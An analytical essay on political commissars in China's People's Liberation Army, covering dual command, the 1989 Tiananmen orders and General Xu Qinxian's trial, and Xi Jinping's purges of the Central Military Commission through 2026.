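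The disagreement may not matter much to the commander. According to Quanticle, the navy has no central promotion board, and party committees decide promotions using reports from the committees below them. The political officer's observations are a key part of those reports. A captain who knows that his commissar reports to higher headquarters on his loyalty will probably be careful around him, whether or not the report is called an evaluation.

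Lim summarises the argument of the political scientist You Ji, who thinks commissars have always been subordinate to commanders in practice. You Ji argues that commanders and their subordinates outnumber political officers on the committees, and that the drive to build a modern army has raised the standing of professional soldiers. The membership of a ship's committee supports the first point. If the executive officers for operations and logistics vote with the captain, he has at least three votes, while the commissar and his deputy have two. But those officers also want promotion, and may be reluctant to vote against the commissar, who reports on them. Lim considers the evidence for You Ji's view uncertain, which seems fair.

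ASCF's *Political Commissars on Chinese Warships Play Crucial Role*, a repost of the USNI News story, quotes Yang as saying that Xi "has tipped the balance a little more to the commissar". The balance probably also varies a good deal from ship to ship, depending on the relative experience of the captain and commissar.

Officers also move between the command and political tracks, so commanders and commissars are not two rival camps. Many political officers started out in the command track, and Allen and colleagues found that those who take over a company's political work generally have no formal training for it. According to a 2021 analysis cited by Lim, five of the air force's chief commissars had previously held senior command posts, and three later commanded the air force. An officer who expects to hold his counterpart's job one day has less reason to fight him over whose job matters more.

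### Do commissars side with their units? Wuhan, July 1967

Li doubts that the commissars supervise anyone very effectively. The army recruits them from its own ranks, pays them on its own scale and decides their promotions. Civilian party secretaries have no authority over them. A commissar's career benefits when his unit looks good, so he has an incentive to report successes and cover up the commander's failures. Li draws on the organisation theorist Anthony Downs, who argued that inspectors are usually half-hearted unless they have a separate career path that rewards them for finding faults.

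As evidence, Li points out that Xi's anti-corruption campaign has caught as many political officers as officers from the military, logistics and armament branches. This is suggestive, but comparing the branches' honesty requires knowing how many officers each has. Taking bribes for promotions is also a different failing from siding with a commander against Beijing.

Cheng Hsiao-shih, a political scientist, argued in *Party-Military Relations in the PRC and Taiwan* (1990) that commissars come to identify with the units they serve in. The Wuhan incident of July 1967 is a useful test of this because the leaders in Beijing and the local army wanted different things. Mao had told the army to support "the left" in the Cultural Revolution, his campaign against supposed enemies inside the party. In Wuhan, rival mass organisations each claimed to be the left. Chen Zaidao, who commanded the military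 region, and his political commissar, Zhong Hanhua, both favoured the more conservative Million Heroes over the radical workers.

In mid-July, envoys from Beijing told Chen and Zhong that they had backed the wrong side. On 20 July, soldiers from the local garrison and members of the Million Heroes seized one of the envoys, Wang Li, and beat him. Mao, who was staying in the city in secret, left by air. Beijing sent in other troops, summoned the two men to the capital and dismissed them.

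Zhong took the same position as his commander, Chen, and suffered the same consequences, as Cheng's argument would predict. But he may have been protecting himself as much as his unit. Both men had been responsible for the army's moves against the radicals that spring, so accepting Beijing's criticism of Chen would have meant accepting it for himself. It was also unclear what loyalty to the party required in 1967, when Mao was encouraging people to attack party officials. The leadership treated the affair as a mutiny at the time and withdrew the charge in 1978.

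Even if Cheng is right, commissars do not necessarily restrain force. Chen and Zhong did not refuse to use troops. They had used them against one faction, and Beijing wanted them to support that faction instead. A commissar who identifies with his unit will resist a massacre if the unit dreads it, but may go along with one if the unit is angry. The same problem applies to the Soviet political officers Colton describes, who mostly acted as the commanders' allies.

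### Delay, divided responsibility and Lim's reply

The most common complaint about the Chinese system is that it is slow. Two leaders and a committee take longer to decide than one commander, and in combat the delay can lead to deaths. The US Army study suggests that American forces could exploit this weakness by trying to confuse or slow the committees' decisions and aggravate tensions between commanders and political officers.

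Critics also argue that shared command blurs responsibility, since each leader may go along with the other to keep the peace. Subordinates may receive conflicting orders or take sides. A commander who feels watched may avoid any initiative that could look disloyal. When two equals disagree, it is not obvious who should give way. A committee can settle the matter by majority vote, but a committee of six can tie. Quanticle adds that no outsider knows how the committees would work in a war.

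Lim, a major in the Singapore Army who studied at the US Marine Corps' staff college, accepts that these concerns are valid but thinks people exaggerate them. He argues that quick decisions matter mainly during active fighting and that most military decisions are not urgent. Western commanders already consult their staffs and senior sergeants when they have time. Discussion can catch one person's errors, and written orders can prevent much of the confusion. Lim finds it logical to share command when there is time and let one person decide when there is not, though he admits that the definition of an emergency is too vague.

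He also points out that Western officers accept limits from people outside the chain of command. Military lawyers advise American commanders on what the law permits, and diplomats advise them on foreign policy. He sees little reason for commanders who accept such limits to reject a political officer who keeps operations in line with the government's aims.

The comparison with lawyers is weaker than it looks, because a commissar's first job is to check loyalty, whereas a lawyer who objects to clearing the square is part of a check on force. Either may slow the order down, but if the party's leaders want the square cleared, the commissar no longer has the main reason to object, though the lawyer still does. Lim replies that every army serves the politicians in power. But in a democracy those politicians can lose an election, and the army is then supposed to serve their opponents.

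Lim's proposal is also much milder than the Chinese system. He would put political officers only in brabrigades or regiments and above, perhaps one rank below the commander, and they would not act as party disciplinarians. Such an officer could advise but would be "ultimately subordinate". This role is closer to that of a Soviet political deputy than a Chinese commissar, and it would not give anyone the power of second approval over orders.

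Lim's general point about time is still a good one, but a delay helps only if somebody uses it to raise a doubt and others listen. He gives no example of a PLA committee that made a better decision because it was slower. Such examples would be hard to find, because the PLA has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

Quanticle expects the delay to make captains cautious. In theory, a captain who saw a chance to sink an enemy ship could declare an emergency, fire and explain himself later. Quanticle doubts that many would do so if their own ship was not in danger, and thinks the navy might save its ships but lose the war. This kind of restraint would come from fear of the committee rather than concern for the enemy sailors, and it would disappear if the committee had voted in advance to attack.

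### Could a committee refuse an order from above?

All of this concerns disagreements inside a unit. An order to use force against a crowd in a capital would probably come from well above a brigade, and a brigade's committee has no recognised right to reject it. Each party committee is subordinate to the one above it. Officials explaining the 2020 regulations listed the "four obediences" among the regulations' organisational principles. One requires lower party bodies to obey higher ones, and another requires the whole party to obey its central leadership. The collective principle does not apply at the top, where the chairman of the CMC has the final say on all major matters.

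A committee that received such an order could discuss how to carry it out, including which route to take and which battalion should go first. It could perhaps also ask headquarters to confirm or reconsider the order. These choices might save lives. But if the committee voted not to go, its members would break party discipline as well as disobey a military order. The leadership could dismiss them, or send another brigade, as it did in Wuhan.

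Lim, Quanticle and the US Army study give no example of a committee voting down an order from above to use force. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because these sources were written to explain how the system works, not to find refusals, and the PLA publishes very little about its committees' deliberations. The rules are also partly secret. Beijing had not released the full text of the 2021 regulations on political work, so Chen and Chuang (2021) had to analyse them without it in *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」*, an article in a Taiwanese military journal.

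Secrecy probably hides the milder forms of resistance best. A committee might spend six hours on a plan that needed one, or choose the slowest road, and nobody outside the unit would know whether it was being careful or stalling. If a commissar talked a commander out of something in private, as in the film, there might be no record. An open refusal is harder to hide, because other units notice when a brigade fails to arrive. But the army could record it as one officer's crime and leave out how his committee had voted. More is known about how individual commanders and commissars responded to the orders to clear Beijing in 1989.

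## Commanders and commissars in Beijing, May and June 1989

On the afternoon of 18 May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian received an order to bring 15,000 armed men into Beijing, where students had occupied Tiananmen Square. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite formation based about 90 miles south of the capital. He objected and said he did not want to take part, but he also passed the order by telephone to his political commissar, Wang Fuyi. A day later the army's leading units were driving towards central Beijing without him.

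For decades historians knew this story mainly from rumours and a few interviews Xu gave after prison. In November 2025, a six-hour video of his secret trial appeared online. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the hearing to 17 March 1990. Wu Renhua, a historian and one of the people who posted the video, would not name his source but said he had checked the details carefully. Two other historians of the protests, Jeremy Brown and Timothy Brook, saw no reason to doubt that the video was authentic, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025).

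The transcripts warrant more caution than the video. The English one, Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), is labeled a full court transcript but condenses six hours into a few pages and reduces the testimony of several witnesses to a line each. The Chinese one, China Digital Times' *1989年徐勤先违抗戒严命令案庭审实录* (2025), is far longer, but its editors prepared it partly with AI and warn that the poor sound may have caused errors.

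### The order of 18 May

Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader and the chairman of the CMC, decided on martial law at a meeting in his home on 17 May. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, accepted the decision but refused to enforce it (Torigian 2026, *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*). The next day Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the CMC, passed the order to a group of military leaders. A few hours later the Beijing Military Region, the headquarters above the 38th, summoned Xu.

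Xu was in a Beijing hospital, weak and in pain after passing a kidney stone the evening before. His deputy chief of staff, Tang Minghong, suggested sending the commissar, Wang, instead. In the longer transcript, Tang testifies that he proposed this to headquarters and was told that the commander himself had to come. The English version omits this exchange. The answer is surprising because Xu and Wang were formally equals. Wu thinks headquarters may have summoned generals one at a time to stop them from sharing their doubts, but that does not explain why it insisted on the commander.

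The region's political commissar, Liu Zhenhua, conveyed the order. The region's commander, Zhou Yibing, was probably absent. According to the indictment in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), Zhou was at another emergency meeting, and Liu did not list him among those present, although Xu remembered seeing him.

Xu took four pages of notes, which the presiding judge read out at the trial. According to the notes, Liu said the leadership wanted about 50,000 men from five formations, who were to carry weapons but try to avoid shooting or killing anyone. Li Laizhu, a deputy commander of the region, then told Xu to bring 300 armoured vehicles, or at least 200, and 50 rounds for each rifle, submachine gun and pistol. New recruits and men of doubtful reliability were to stay behind. The notes also record that the premier had the power to declare martial law, but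 legal scholars were still working out whether this power covered the capital.

Xu told the court that he first asked practical questions, such as what "other weapons" meant, and then said he disagreed. He called the protests a political matter involving the masses, which the leadership should settle mainly by political means. If it needed force, he said, the police, the armed police and the Beijing garrison were enough. If it insisted on using field armies, it should keep them outside the city as a deterrent. He proposed that the Politburo, the government and the CMC meet to discuss the matter, and said the National People's Congress, China's legislature, could also discuss it. He also asked how armed soldiers were supposed to carry out such a task, and whom they should hit, when good and bad people were mixed together.

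By asking these questions, the commander was acting as a check on the use of force, while the political officer in the room argued for the order.

Xu then suggested that headquarters send the order to his army directly. His superiors said it would look bad to go around the commander. He replied that the army obeyed the party, not any one man, so it made no difference who passed the order on. He also asked who would be responsible if something went wrong. They answered that they would all share the responsibility, and he said it would still fall on whoever was directly in charge. A general at the meeting, Dai Jingsheng, later told investigators that the others sat in silence for about a minute.

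In the end Xu agreed to pass on the order. He went to a small room beside the operations centre and telephoned Wang.

### How the 38th moved without its commander

Wang did not need Xu's consent to act. According to testimony that Torigian quotes in *唐志学:解读38军军长徐勤先庭审,他为何六四抗命?*, an episode of the Chinese-language podcast 不明白播客, Wang at once called a meeting of the army's party standing committee. He relayed the order and described Xu's attitude, and the members agreed that they had to make Xu carry out the order.

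Wang then rang Xu. He said that Xu was free to raise his objections with higher levels but had to obey, because his refusal would affect the whole army. Since Xu was ill, Wang offered to let him appear only at the important events and leave the detailed work to the others. The 38th could evidently manage without Xu's orders, but Wang still wanted him to command it in name. Torigian thinks a commander's sudden disappearance would have been politically awkward, because rumours about the 38th were already spreading.

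Wang told investigators after the crackdown that nobody on the committee had questioned the order itself. He had every reason to present his colleagues as loyal, so he may have left out doubts that somebody voiced. But the committee clearly did not stop the army.

At about seven that evening Xu called Liu from a guest house. He said he had passed on the order and did not want anyone to come to him about it again. Liu criticised him, told him not to concern himself with the troops any more, and advised him to look after his health. Xu went back to the hospital, where Wu Yunzhong, the 38th's deputy political commissar, also tried to change his mind.

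On 19 May Xu's colleagues persuaded him to lead the army after all, and he gave instructions on how to prepare. But Yang had decided the night before to remove him from command, and senior leaders cut off his contact with the 38th's officers. He was formally dismissed on 23 May.

According to the journalist Zhang Wanshu, whom Torigian cites, the 38th Group Army set out east from Pingguoyuan in western Beijing at four in the afternoon on 19 May. Crowds blocked it for more than nine hours. After one in the morning, most of the troops turned into nearby military compounds, and people applauded what looked like a retreat. Xu's refusal had not noticeably delayed the army, but residents kept it from reaching the square that night.

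Xu had foreseen that the army could easily replace him. He told the court that nobody needed to look for someone else, because a group of people led the 38th and it still had a deputy commander, a political commissar and a chief of staff. In 1920, another signature was enough to get around Stalin's refusal. In 1989 the leadership had even less to arrange, because Xu had delivered the order to the man who could act on it. The paired posts were not the only reason the 38th could move, since an army with a single head would also have had a deputy to take over. But Wang already led the party committee and could assemble it within hours.

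### What Xu said and what he denied

The prosecutors built much of their case on one alleged remark. According to Liu and other witnesses, Xu said that the state should issue such an order and that it was wrong to issue it in the party's name. Xu repeatedly denied this. He admitted saying that the National People's Congress could also hold a discussion, but said he had mentioned it only after the Politburo, the government and the CMC. He told the judges that the prosecutors had reversed his order of priority, and that the party's absolute leadership of the army was not in question.

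Torigian tends to believe Xu. A general who had spent his career in the PLA is unlikely to have told his superiors that the legislature commanded it, and the prosecutors had a motive to exaggerate. Some of the party's moderates had hoped that an emergency session of the legislature would find a peaceful solution, so after the crackdown the leadership wanted to show that the legislature had no independent say. But Xu was facing prison and also had a motive to play down his words. The video cannot establish what the men said at a meeting ten months earlier.

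Another disputed sentence differs between the English and Chinese texts. In the English indictment, Xu says he could not carry out the task "regardless of" the weapons. In the longer Chinese transcript, the alleged words mean that he could not carry out such a task *with* weapons. The Chinese version fits the rest of his argument much better. In April, thousands of men from the 38th had gone to Beijing unarmed to help keep order, and Xu told the court that clashes then were unlikely to cause much bloodshed because the soldiers had no guns. He thought bringing guns and armoured vehicles into an angry crowd would make bloodshed almost unavoidable.

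According to the trial record, Xu received the order orally, so there was nothing to sign. Xu said he had suggested near the end of the meeting that headquarters issue it in writing, because his notes were rough and it would be hard to establish the facts if something went wrong. His superiors replied that in war the written order often follows later, and he accepted this. The record therefore does not support popular accounts that involve a missing signature. China Digital Times writes in its introduction that Xu refused because the order he saw had Deng's signature but not Zhao's, and Human Rights in China writes that he refused to sign the order.

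The idea that an order needed several signatures nevertheless existed in the army. Torigian points to a 1968 rule that units of battalion size and above could move only with the approval of both Mao and his deputy, Lin Biao. On 24 May 1989, Yang complained that people were asking why Deng could move troops by himself when the CMC had three chairmen. He answered that in the army the chief was responsible, and that he and Zhao only assisted Deng. Under that principle, Xu could not have relied on a countersignature at the top even if he had wanted to.

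Xu's main defence was that his army, the 38th, had to carry out the order, but he personally did not want to take part. The presiding judge told him that a general, unlike an ordinary soldier, could not choose whether to join in. Xu conceded that for a commander, not taking part meant not carrying out the order, but he pointed out that he had passed it on and had not obstructed the troops. His lawyers called his conduct "passive non-execution".

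Xu also appealed to the party's rules. Principles adopted in 1980, after the Cultural Revolution, oblige members who disagree with a decision to carry it out anyway, except in an extreme emergency where doing so would immediately cause serious consequences. Xu told the court he had thought this order was bound to have such consequences, though he also called his attitude a mistake. This is one of the few party rules that allowed an officer to refuse an order on grounds other than suspected disloyalty. The exception did not protect him, since the judges wanted to know whether he had obeyed, and it names no one who could decide, before the troops moved, whether a refusal met its terms.

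Concern for the protesters may not have been Xu's only motive. Torigian connects his worries to the 38th's experience in the Cultural Revolution. The army moved to Hebei in 1967 and backed the radicals there, and seven people died in fighting in the city of Baoding that June. Many officers later lost their careers over their actions in those years. A general who remembered this had good reason to ask who would take the blame. Xu spoke of both blame and bloodshed, and in May 1989 both fears were reasons for the same choice.

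The court sentenced him to five years in prison, and the party expelled him. He then lived under restrictions in Shijiazhuang. In 2011 he told a caller that there was no point in regretting something he had already done. He died in 2021.

### The 38th at Muxidi, 3 and 4 June

After Xu's removal, the leadership wanted to be sure of his army's loyalty. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014), which draws on internal army documents acquired by the Princeton University Library, reports that the 38th's officers assembled to condemn their former commander and pledge complete obedience. But rumours persisted that the 38th had refused to enter Beijing. Li Xiaoming, a radar operator in the 39th Group Army, took extra ammunition on 3 June because he was afraid his unit might have to fight the 38th.

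That day the troops received orders to take the square by early the next morning "at any cost". According to Wu, the leadership approved live fire between 9:30 and 10 p.m. The approval passed down the chain of command by word of mouth, did not specify whether to shoot into the air or at people, and probably did not reach every unit.

The 38th came in from the west under a new commander. At Muxidi, a neighbourhood on the main avenue, it met some of the fiercest resistance of the night. Wang Yongli, who was riding with the army, told Jacobs and Buckley that people threw bricks and bottles and attacked vehicles with iron bars. The soldiers fired first into the air and then into the crowd, and he said that nobody had told them to shoot. In Wu's account, as Torigian summarises it, the soldiers shot people who were blocking the road and others who were only shouting from the roadside. They also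 sprayed apartment blocks with gunfire, including one that housed senior officials and the widows of party elders. The victims' list kept by Human Rights in China includes Lu Chunlin, a 27-year-old philosophy student who died at Muxidi that night after giving his identity card to a passer-by to take back to his university.

Torigian says he does not know whether fewer people would have been killed under Xu. The pledge of obedience could have made the 38th's officers more eager to prove themselves, but the soldiers' fear, their vague orders, and their lack of shields and tear gas also contributed to the killing that night. None of the accounts of Muxidi describes what Wang or the 38th's other political officers did there.

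Nobody has established how many people died in Beijing. A report to the Politburo on 19 June counted 218 civilians and 23 soldiers and armed police. The government's public estimate was about 300 dead. Jacobs and Buckley give a range of hundreds to more than 1,000 civilian deaths, and the newspaper's report of 2025 refers to hundreds of dead, or thousands by some estimates. Firstpost's *Trial video of Chinese general who refused to kill youths* (2025) repeats a figure of up to 10,000 but deserves much less weight because it doesn't explain where the figure comes from. All these figures cover the whole crackdown, not just the deaths caused by the 38th.

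### The 28th Group Army

A few hours after the shooting, another army stopped in the same place. The best-known account is by Wu, then a young university teacher who took part in the protests. According to China Change's *The Historian of the Tiananmen Movement and the June Fourth Massacre* (2016), he was among the last few thousand people to leave the square in the early morning of 4 June. On his way back to his college he saw tanks drive into a line of students and kill 11 of them. He is not a neutral observer, but he has spent decades collecting evidence on the army's part in the crackdown.

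In Wu's passage on the 28th Army, which Torigian read aloud on the podcast, thousands of people surrounded more than 100 of the army's vehicles at Muxidi at about seven in the morning on 4 June. About a dozen armoured vehicles stood in front of dozens of trucks full of soldiers. People told the soldiers about the killings of the night before, but the soldiers insisted that the people's army would never fire on the people. Some young men then brought blood-soaked clothes from the nearby Fuxing Hospital. Many soldiers then tore off their insignia, and a few threw their rifles into the moat.

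Liu Huaqing, who was in overall charge of the martial law troops, sent a helicopter at about half past twelve. Its loudspeakers repeated that the CMC's leaders had ordered the army not to let itself be blocked, and to strike back if anyone tried. Wu interprets this as permission to open fire. The 28th did not advance all afternoon and finally withdrew.

The investigation that followed lasted nearly six months. In November 1989 the leadership demoted both heads of the 28th to posts outside the field army. He Yanran, the commander, became a deputy commander of the Anhui provincial military district, and Zhang Mingchun, the political commissar, became a deputy political commissar in Jilin province. Wu writes that Zhang fell ill and died in low spirits a year later.

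Wu confirms that the leadership demoted both men, but his account does not show what Zhang did at Muxidi. Zhang may have agreed with He that they would not fire their way through the crowd, or even persuaded him. Zhang may instead have wanted to advance and failed to get his way. Or both men may have had little choice, because an army cannot easily attack when its soldiers are throwing away their rifles.

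Zhang's demotion is weak evidence for any of these possibilities. If he had helped to hold the troops back, the leadership would have wanted to punish him. But a commissar is responsible for his soldiers' loyalty and fighting spirit, and theirs had collapsed in public, so he was likely to lose his post even if he had urged them forward all day. He also shared formal responsibility with the commander, and after the Wuhan incident in 1967 Beijing had likewise dismissed a commander and his commissar together.

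The case of the 28th comes closer than any other known so far to showing that a political officer helped stop a use of force the party's leaders wanted. Someone in authority at Muxidi decided not to order an attack, or at least did not insist on one, and the commissar was one of the two men best placed to make that choice. The findings of the six-month investigation would probably show what part he played, but the army has not released them.

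Some commanders held back without telling anyone. Li, the radar operator, said his division commander, Xu Feng, learned of the bloodshed on the night of 3 June and kept his troops in the eastern suburbs. Xu pretended his radio was broken while headquarters kept calling to ask where the division was. Li did not mention the division's political commissar, who would have had to be deceived, persuaded or willing to keep quiet.

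### Why Xu went to prison

Xu refused openly and alone, before his army had moved, and his objection had almost no effect on the 38th. No open refusal has been documented at the 28th, but an entire column failed to advance, so the army did not carry out an order from the CMC. Responsibility for that was spread over Zhang and He, their staff and several thousand men. Yet Xu was punished more severely, with five years in prison, while Zhang and He were given worse jobs.

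Xu had less power to block the order than He and Zhang, mostly because the leadership could find a substitute for him more easily. Headquarters could replace him on the evening of 18 May with one decision by Yang, and it had a willing commissar and a functioning committee. A new commander at Muxidi would have faced the same crowd with the same demoralised soldiers. The helicopter was an attempt to bypass He and Zhang and give the order directly to the troops, but it also failed. In Moscow two years later, doubts about whether soldiers would fire likewise mattered more than any one officer's dissent.

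But by then other armies had already taken the square, so the 28th's column could stay at Muxidi without endangering the operation. If the 38th had stopped there twelve hours earlier, the leadership would probably have pressed it much harder or sent another army along the same road. The 28th's inaction may well have spared people at Muxidi on 4 June, after the 38th had already shot others there.

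Torigian argues that punishments in the Chinese Communist Party depend more on political need than on the act. Xu's case had become public almost at once. Leaflets in the square called him a hero of democracy, and the prosecutors read out foreign news reports of his refusal as evidence of the harm he had done. Yang also had to consider that other generals might ask to be excused, and making an example of Xu was a way to prevent this. Trying the 28th's leaders in 1990 would have had the opposite effect, because it would have publicized the fact that a whole army had stood still.

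He and Zhang could also claim that they had been unable to advance, which would have been hard to disprove, whereas Xu had told a room full of senior officers that he was unwilling. Seven retired generals who signed a petition against using the army in Beijing seem to have escaped formal punishment, but they commanded no troops and so had no order to disobey.

The penalties of 1989 made delay look much safer than objecting openly to an officer who wanted to avoid killing civilians. That is bad for a system of second approval, which depends on people stating their doubts early enough for someone to act on them. Xu gave his reasons two weeks before the killing began, and the commissars who heard them tried to change his mind.

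## The party's control of its own political officers under Xi Jinping

When Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing in 1989, his political commissar helped to get it moving without him. In November 2024, China's defence ministry announced that Miao Hua, the admiral at the top of the commissars' hierarchy as head of the CMC's Political Work Department, had been suspended. By December 2026, five of the CMC's seven members in 2022 had fallen from power. The only one left besides its chairman, Xi Jinping, had made his name investigating other officers.

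### One signature at the top

Under the Chairman Responsibility System, the chairman of the CMC decides, and the other members assist him. China's constitution has included this rule since 1982, and Yang Shangkun invoked it in May 1989. Under Xi, who became chairman in November 2012, it has grown into a large body of regulations, most of them secret. Snape pieces together their contents in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* from official interviews, newspapers and Chinese academic articles.

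The most important are the CMC's Work Rules, which Xi's commission revised at its first executive meeting. According to the account Snape cites, the chairman must approve troop operations, the appointment and removal of senior officers, and other "major items". He must also review and sign every official document issued in the CMC's name. He must approve the commission's executive meetings and their agendas, and he either chairs the meetings or chooses a vice-chairman to do so. A vice-chairman also needs his signature to leave Beijing to inspect troops.

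Xi's rules require the person giving an order to sign it, and Snape describes no requirement for a second signature. Trotsky's 1918 order also made a signature mandatory, but it was the commissar's and served as a check on orders given by someone else.

The system also settles who speaks for the party. In 1989 Deng chaired the CMC while Zhao Ziyang was general secretary, and the two disagreed about martial law. Jiang Zemin kept the chairmanship until 2004, two years after Hu Jintao had succeeded him as party leader. Xi's doctrine requires one person to hold both posts. A lesser source of confusion was that the party and the state each have a CMC, with the same members taking office in one four to six months before the other. Until 2017 the party's charter did not mention the chairman's responsibility, so officers in a crisis might have wondered which commission's chairman to obey.

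Party committees below the CMC still discuss and vote, so the system is formally consistent with collective leadership, but it applies to them too. Since 2014 it has relied on three "mechanisms": lower bodies request instructions and report back, inspectors check compliance, and better information flows up to the chairman. If a committee has to ask before it settles a major matter, its vote is closer to a recommendation than a decision. Snape adds that the duty to comply covers Xi's military reforms, so questioning a decision about them could count as disloyalty.

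### Removing the people in between

The reforms that began in 2015 removed several powerful intermediaries. Xi disbanded the army's four general departments, whose heads had sat on the CMC, and replaced seven military regions with five theatre commands. He also became commander-in-chief of the CMC's joint operations centre, which gave him a more direct channel to the troops. In 1989 Deng's order passed through Yang and the Beijing Military Region before it reached Xu. Anyone in that chain could have objected to the order as well as plotted against Deng.

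The reforms also stopped local party secretaries from serving as first commissars of reserve units. The secretaries' careers did not depend on the army, unlike those of the ordinary commissars whose supervision Li doubted, though they may have paid little attention to reservists. Xi evidently preferred a single line of command to supervision from outside it.

Xi had the recent example of two intermediaries, vice-chairmen Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, who had run much of the army under Hu. Xu had earlier headed its political department. After investigators opened cases against them, the party accused both of hollowing out the Chairman Responsibility System. Snape points out that the party was applying its standard retroactively, since their conduct may have seemed legitimate at the time. In 2018 the CMC sent out six inspection teams to check that units were complying with the system.

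### Miao Hua and the rules for political officers

Miao's department oversaw promotions for the whole military, including the commissars' reports that informed them. Its head could therefore influence the choice of both unit commanders and the commissars who monitored them.

The party expelled Miao in October 2025 together with He Weidong, a CMC vice-chairman. The defence ministry said He Weidong was suspected of crimes involving "an exceptionally large amount of money", according to *China's Politburo shrinks as graft crackdown spreads* (2026), a Reuters timeline. The navy's political commissar had also lost his post by then. A year later the party expelled Liu Qingsong, the former political commissar of the Eastern Theatre Command, which is responsible for operations around Taiwan.

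In July 2025, between Miao's suspension and his expulsion, the CMC issued new rules for political officers. The rules' title included the aims of eliminating "toxic influences" and restoring the officers' "image and authority", implying that they had lost some of both. The CMC did not publish the 22 provisions, so Tang (2025), in *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System*, inferred their likely content from 18 official articles, many of them in the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*. Political officers were to be loyal to the party's centre, resist favouritism in promotions, stop trading favours and listen to ordinary soldiers. One commentary praised Zhu De, a commander who in 1935 refused to join a rival of Mao's.

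Tang concludes that the leadership worried less about money than about improper personal ties, and that He and Miao probably lost Xi's trust by managing personnel badly. This is plausible, but newspaper commentaries on a secret regulation can't establish what the two men did. The commentaries also avoided the CMC and the high commands, and focused on how junior political officers should behave.

### Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli

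The authorities then turned to commanders, announcing on 24 January 2026 that they were investigating Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Zhang was one of the few senior officers with combat experience, and his father had fought beside Xi's in the civil war. Observers had long regarded Zhang as Xi's closest military ally, according to *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

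A *PLA Daily* editorial that day accused both men of "seriously trampling on" the Chairman Responsibility System. On 28 August the state removed them from its CMC, as AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported. On 21 September the Politburo approved their expulsion from the party. Xinhua's English report, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), lists the official charges as forming "self-serving cliques", disloyalty, dereliction of duty, and taking huge bribes to help others win promotion. It does not repeat January's charge about the Chairman Responsibility System. Military prosecutors were to take over the cases.

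The Central Committee, the several hundred senior leaders who formally run the party between congresses, confirmed the expulsions at its meeting of 26 to 29 October. It expelled 33 people in all, including 16 generals by the count in the Khaama Press opinion article *China's Record Party Purge*. Only 279 of the 376 people named to the committee in 2022 attended. Neil Thomas, who studies Chinese politics, called the 74 percent attendance rate the lowest since Mao's time, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

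Zhang Shengmin, the general in NPR's headline, was a former political commissar who had gone on to head the military's discipline inspectors. The inspectors investigate corruption and breaches of party rules. They worked under the army's political department until Xi's reforms gave them their own commission, which answers to the CMC. Zhang Shengmin became a vice-chairman of the CMC in October 2025 and joined the Politburo a year later. His successor as chief inspector, Zhang Shuguang, was promoted to full general in July 2026. ECNS's *Two senior PLA officers promoted to rank of general* (2026) describes him as a veteran of discipline work.

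According to ECNS, Xi's other recent promotions to that rank were two theatre commanders in December 2025 and the air force's commander, promoted alongside Zhang Shuguang in July. None of the four was serving as a political commissar.

### Who is left in December 2026

The CMC now consists of Xi and Zhang Shengmin. The South Korean broadcaster SBS listed the five members who had gone by early December: Miao, He, Zhang Youxia, Liu and Li Shangfu, a former defence minister. The October meeting filled none of their seats, according to The Indian Express' *Why India should observe China's Fifth Plenum*. In 2025 Tang predicted that Xi would be slow to fill such posts because he could not yet trust the system that would recommend the candidates. Tang thought this might also explain why Dong Jun was still not on the CMC after nearly two years as defence minister.

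The theatre commands are in better shape, but their political leadership is noticeably weaker than their military leadership. UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China's plenum* relays a South China Morning Post analysis that identified nine officers from the command insignia they wore at the October meeting. Earlier reports had confirmed the commanders of the Eastern and Central theatres, both full generals. The other three commanders and all the commissars the newspaper could identify were only likely or acting appointees, and none of the commissars was a full general. The newspaper found no obvious commissar for the Southern Theatre, which covers the South China Sea.

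Grade matters more than rank, so a commissar who is a lieutenant general can be the equal of a commander who is a full general. But an acting commissar is poorly placed to oppose anyone, because he still has to earn his confirmation and knows what happened to many of his predecessors.

### Four explanations

Corruption, the official explanation, should be taken seriously, but it doesn't alone explain why investigators reached Zhang and Liu when they did, because the sale of promotions was already widespread when Xi took power. The charges against both men describe this trade, and officers who had bought their posts would be a danger to any army. *China's Politburo shrinks as graft crackdown spreads* cites analysts who found the bribery charges ordinary and the charges of disloyalty unusually explicit.

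The accusations of clique-building suggest factional rivalry. The order of events gives this some support, because He's expulsion left Zhang Youxia as the only long-standing vice-chairman, and Zhang fell three months later. But if one faction had defeated another, some of the winners should have remained, and the main survivor is an inspector. The word "clique" also comes from the accusers, and in party usage it can refer to anything from a conspiracy to a general looking after his former subordinates.

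Neither the published charges nor Snape's study identifies a decision that Zhang or Liu opposed, and Snape deliberately leaves open what the two men did. A disagreement over policy would fit the January editorial, since resisting Xi's reforms could count as a breach of the chairman's system. Zhang's combat experience would have given weight to any objection he made.

The remaining possible explanation for the purge is that Xi wants to secure his personal control. The party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027, and most observers expect Xi to seek a fourth term there. Khaama Press cites CSIS's finding that many of the generals Xi personally promoted have been purged, and infers that he trusts almost no one. In VOA's *China investigates Shanghai Party chief in latest blow to political elite*, the exiled activist Yang Jianli argues that Xi cannot allow another centre of power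 to emerge, though Yang was discussing a civilian, Shanghai's party chief. Thomas offers a less personal reading in the same report, saying Xi believes that strict discipline will save the party from the fate of the Soviet Union.

These explanations overlap. An officer who owes his promotion to a general's favour may feel loyal to that general, whether or not he paid for it. Selling promotions is therefore corrupt, but it also builds a faction and weakens the chairman's control of the army. Official statements similarly call the two generals' political and economic wrongdoing "intertwined". Control over appointments seems the most likely link between the explanations, since it also fits Miao's post and the rules of July 2025. Evidence from the trials might show whether Xi feared a particular network or simply found out how the system worked, but military courts are unlikely to publish it.

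### The articles on collective leadership

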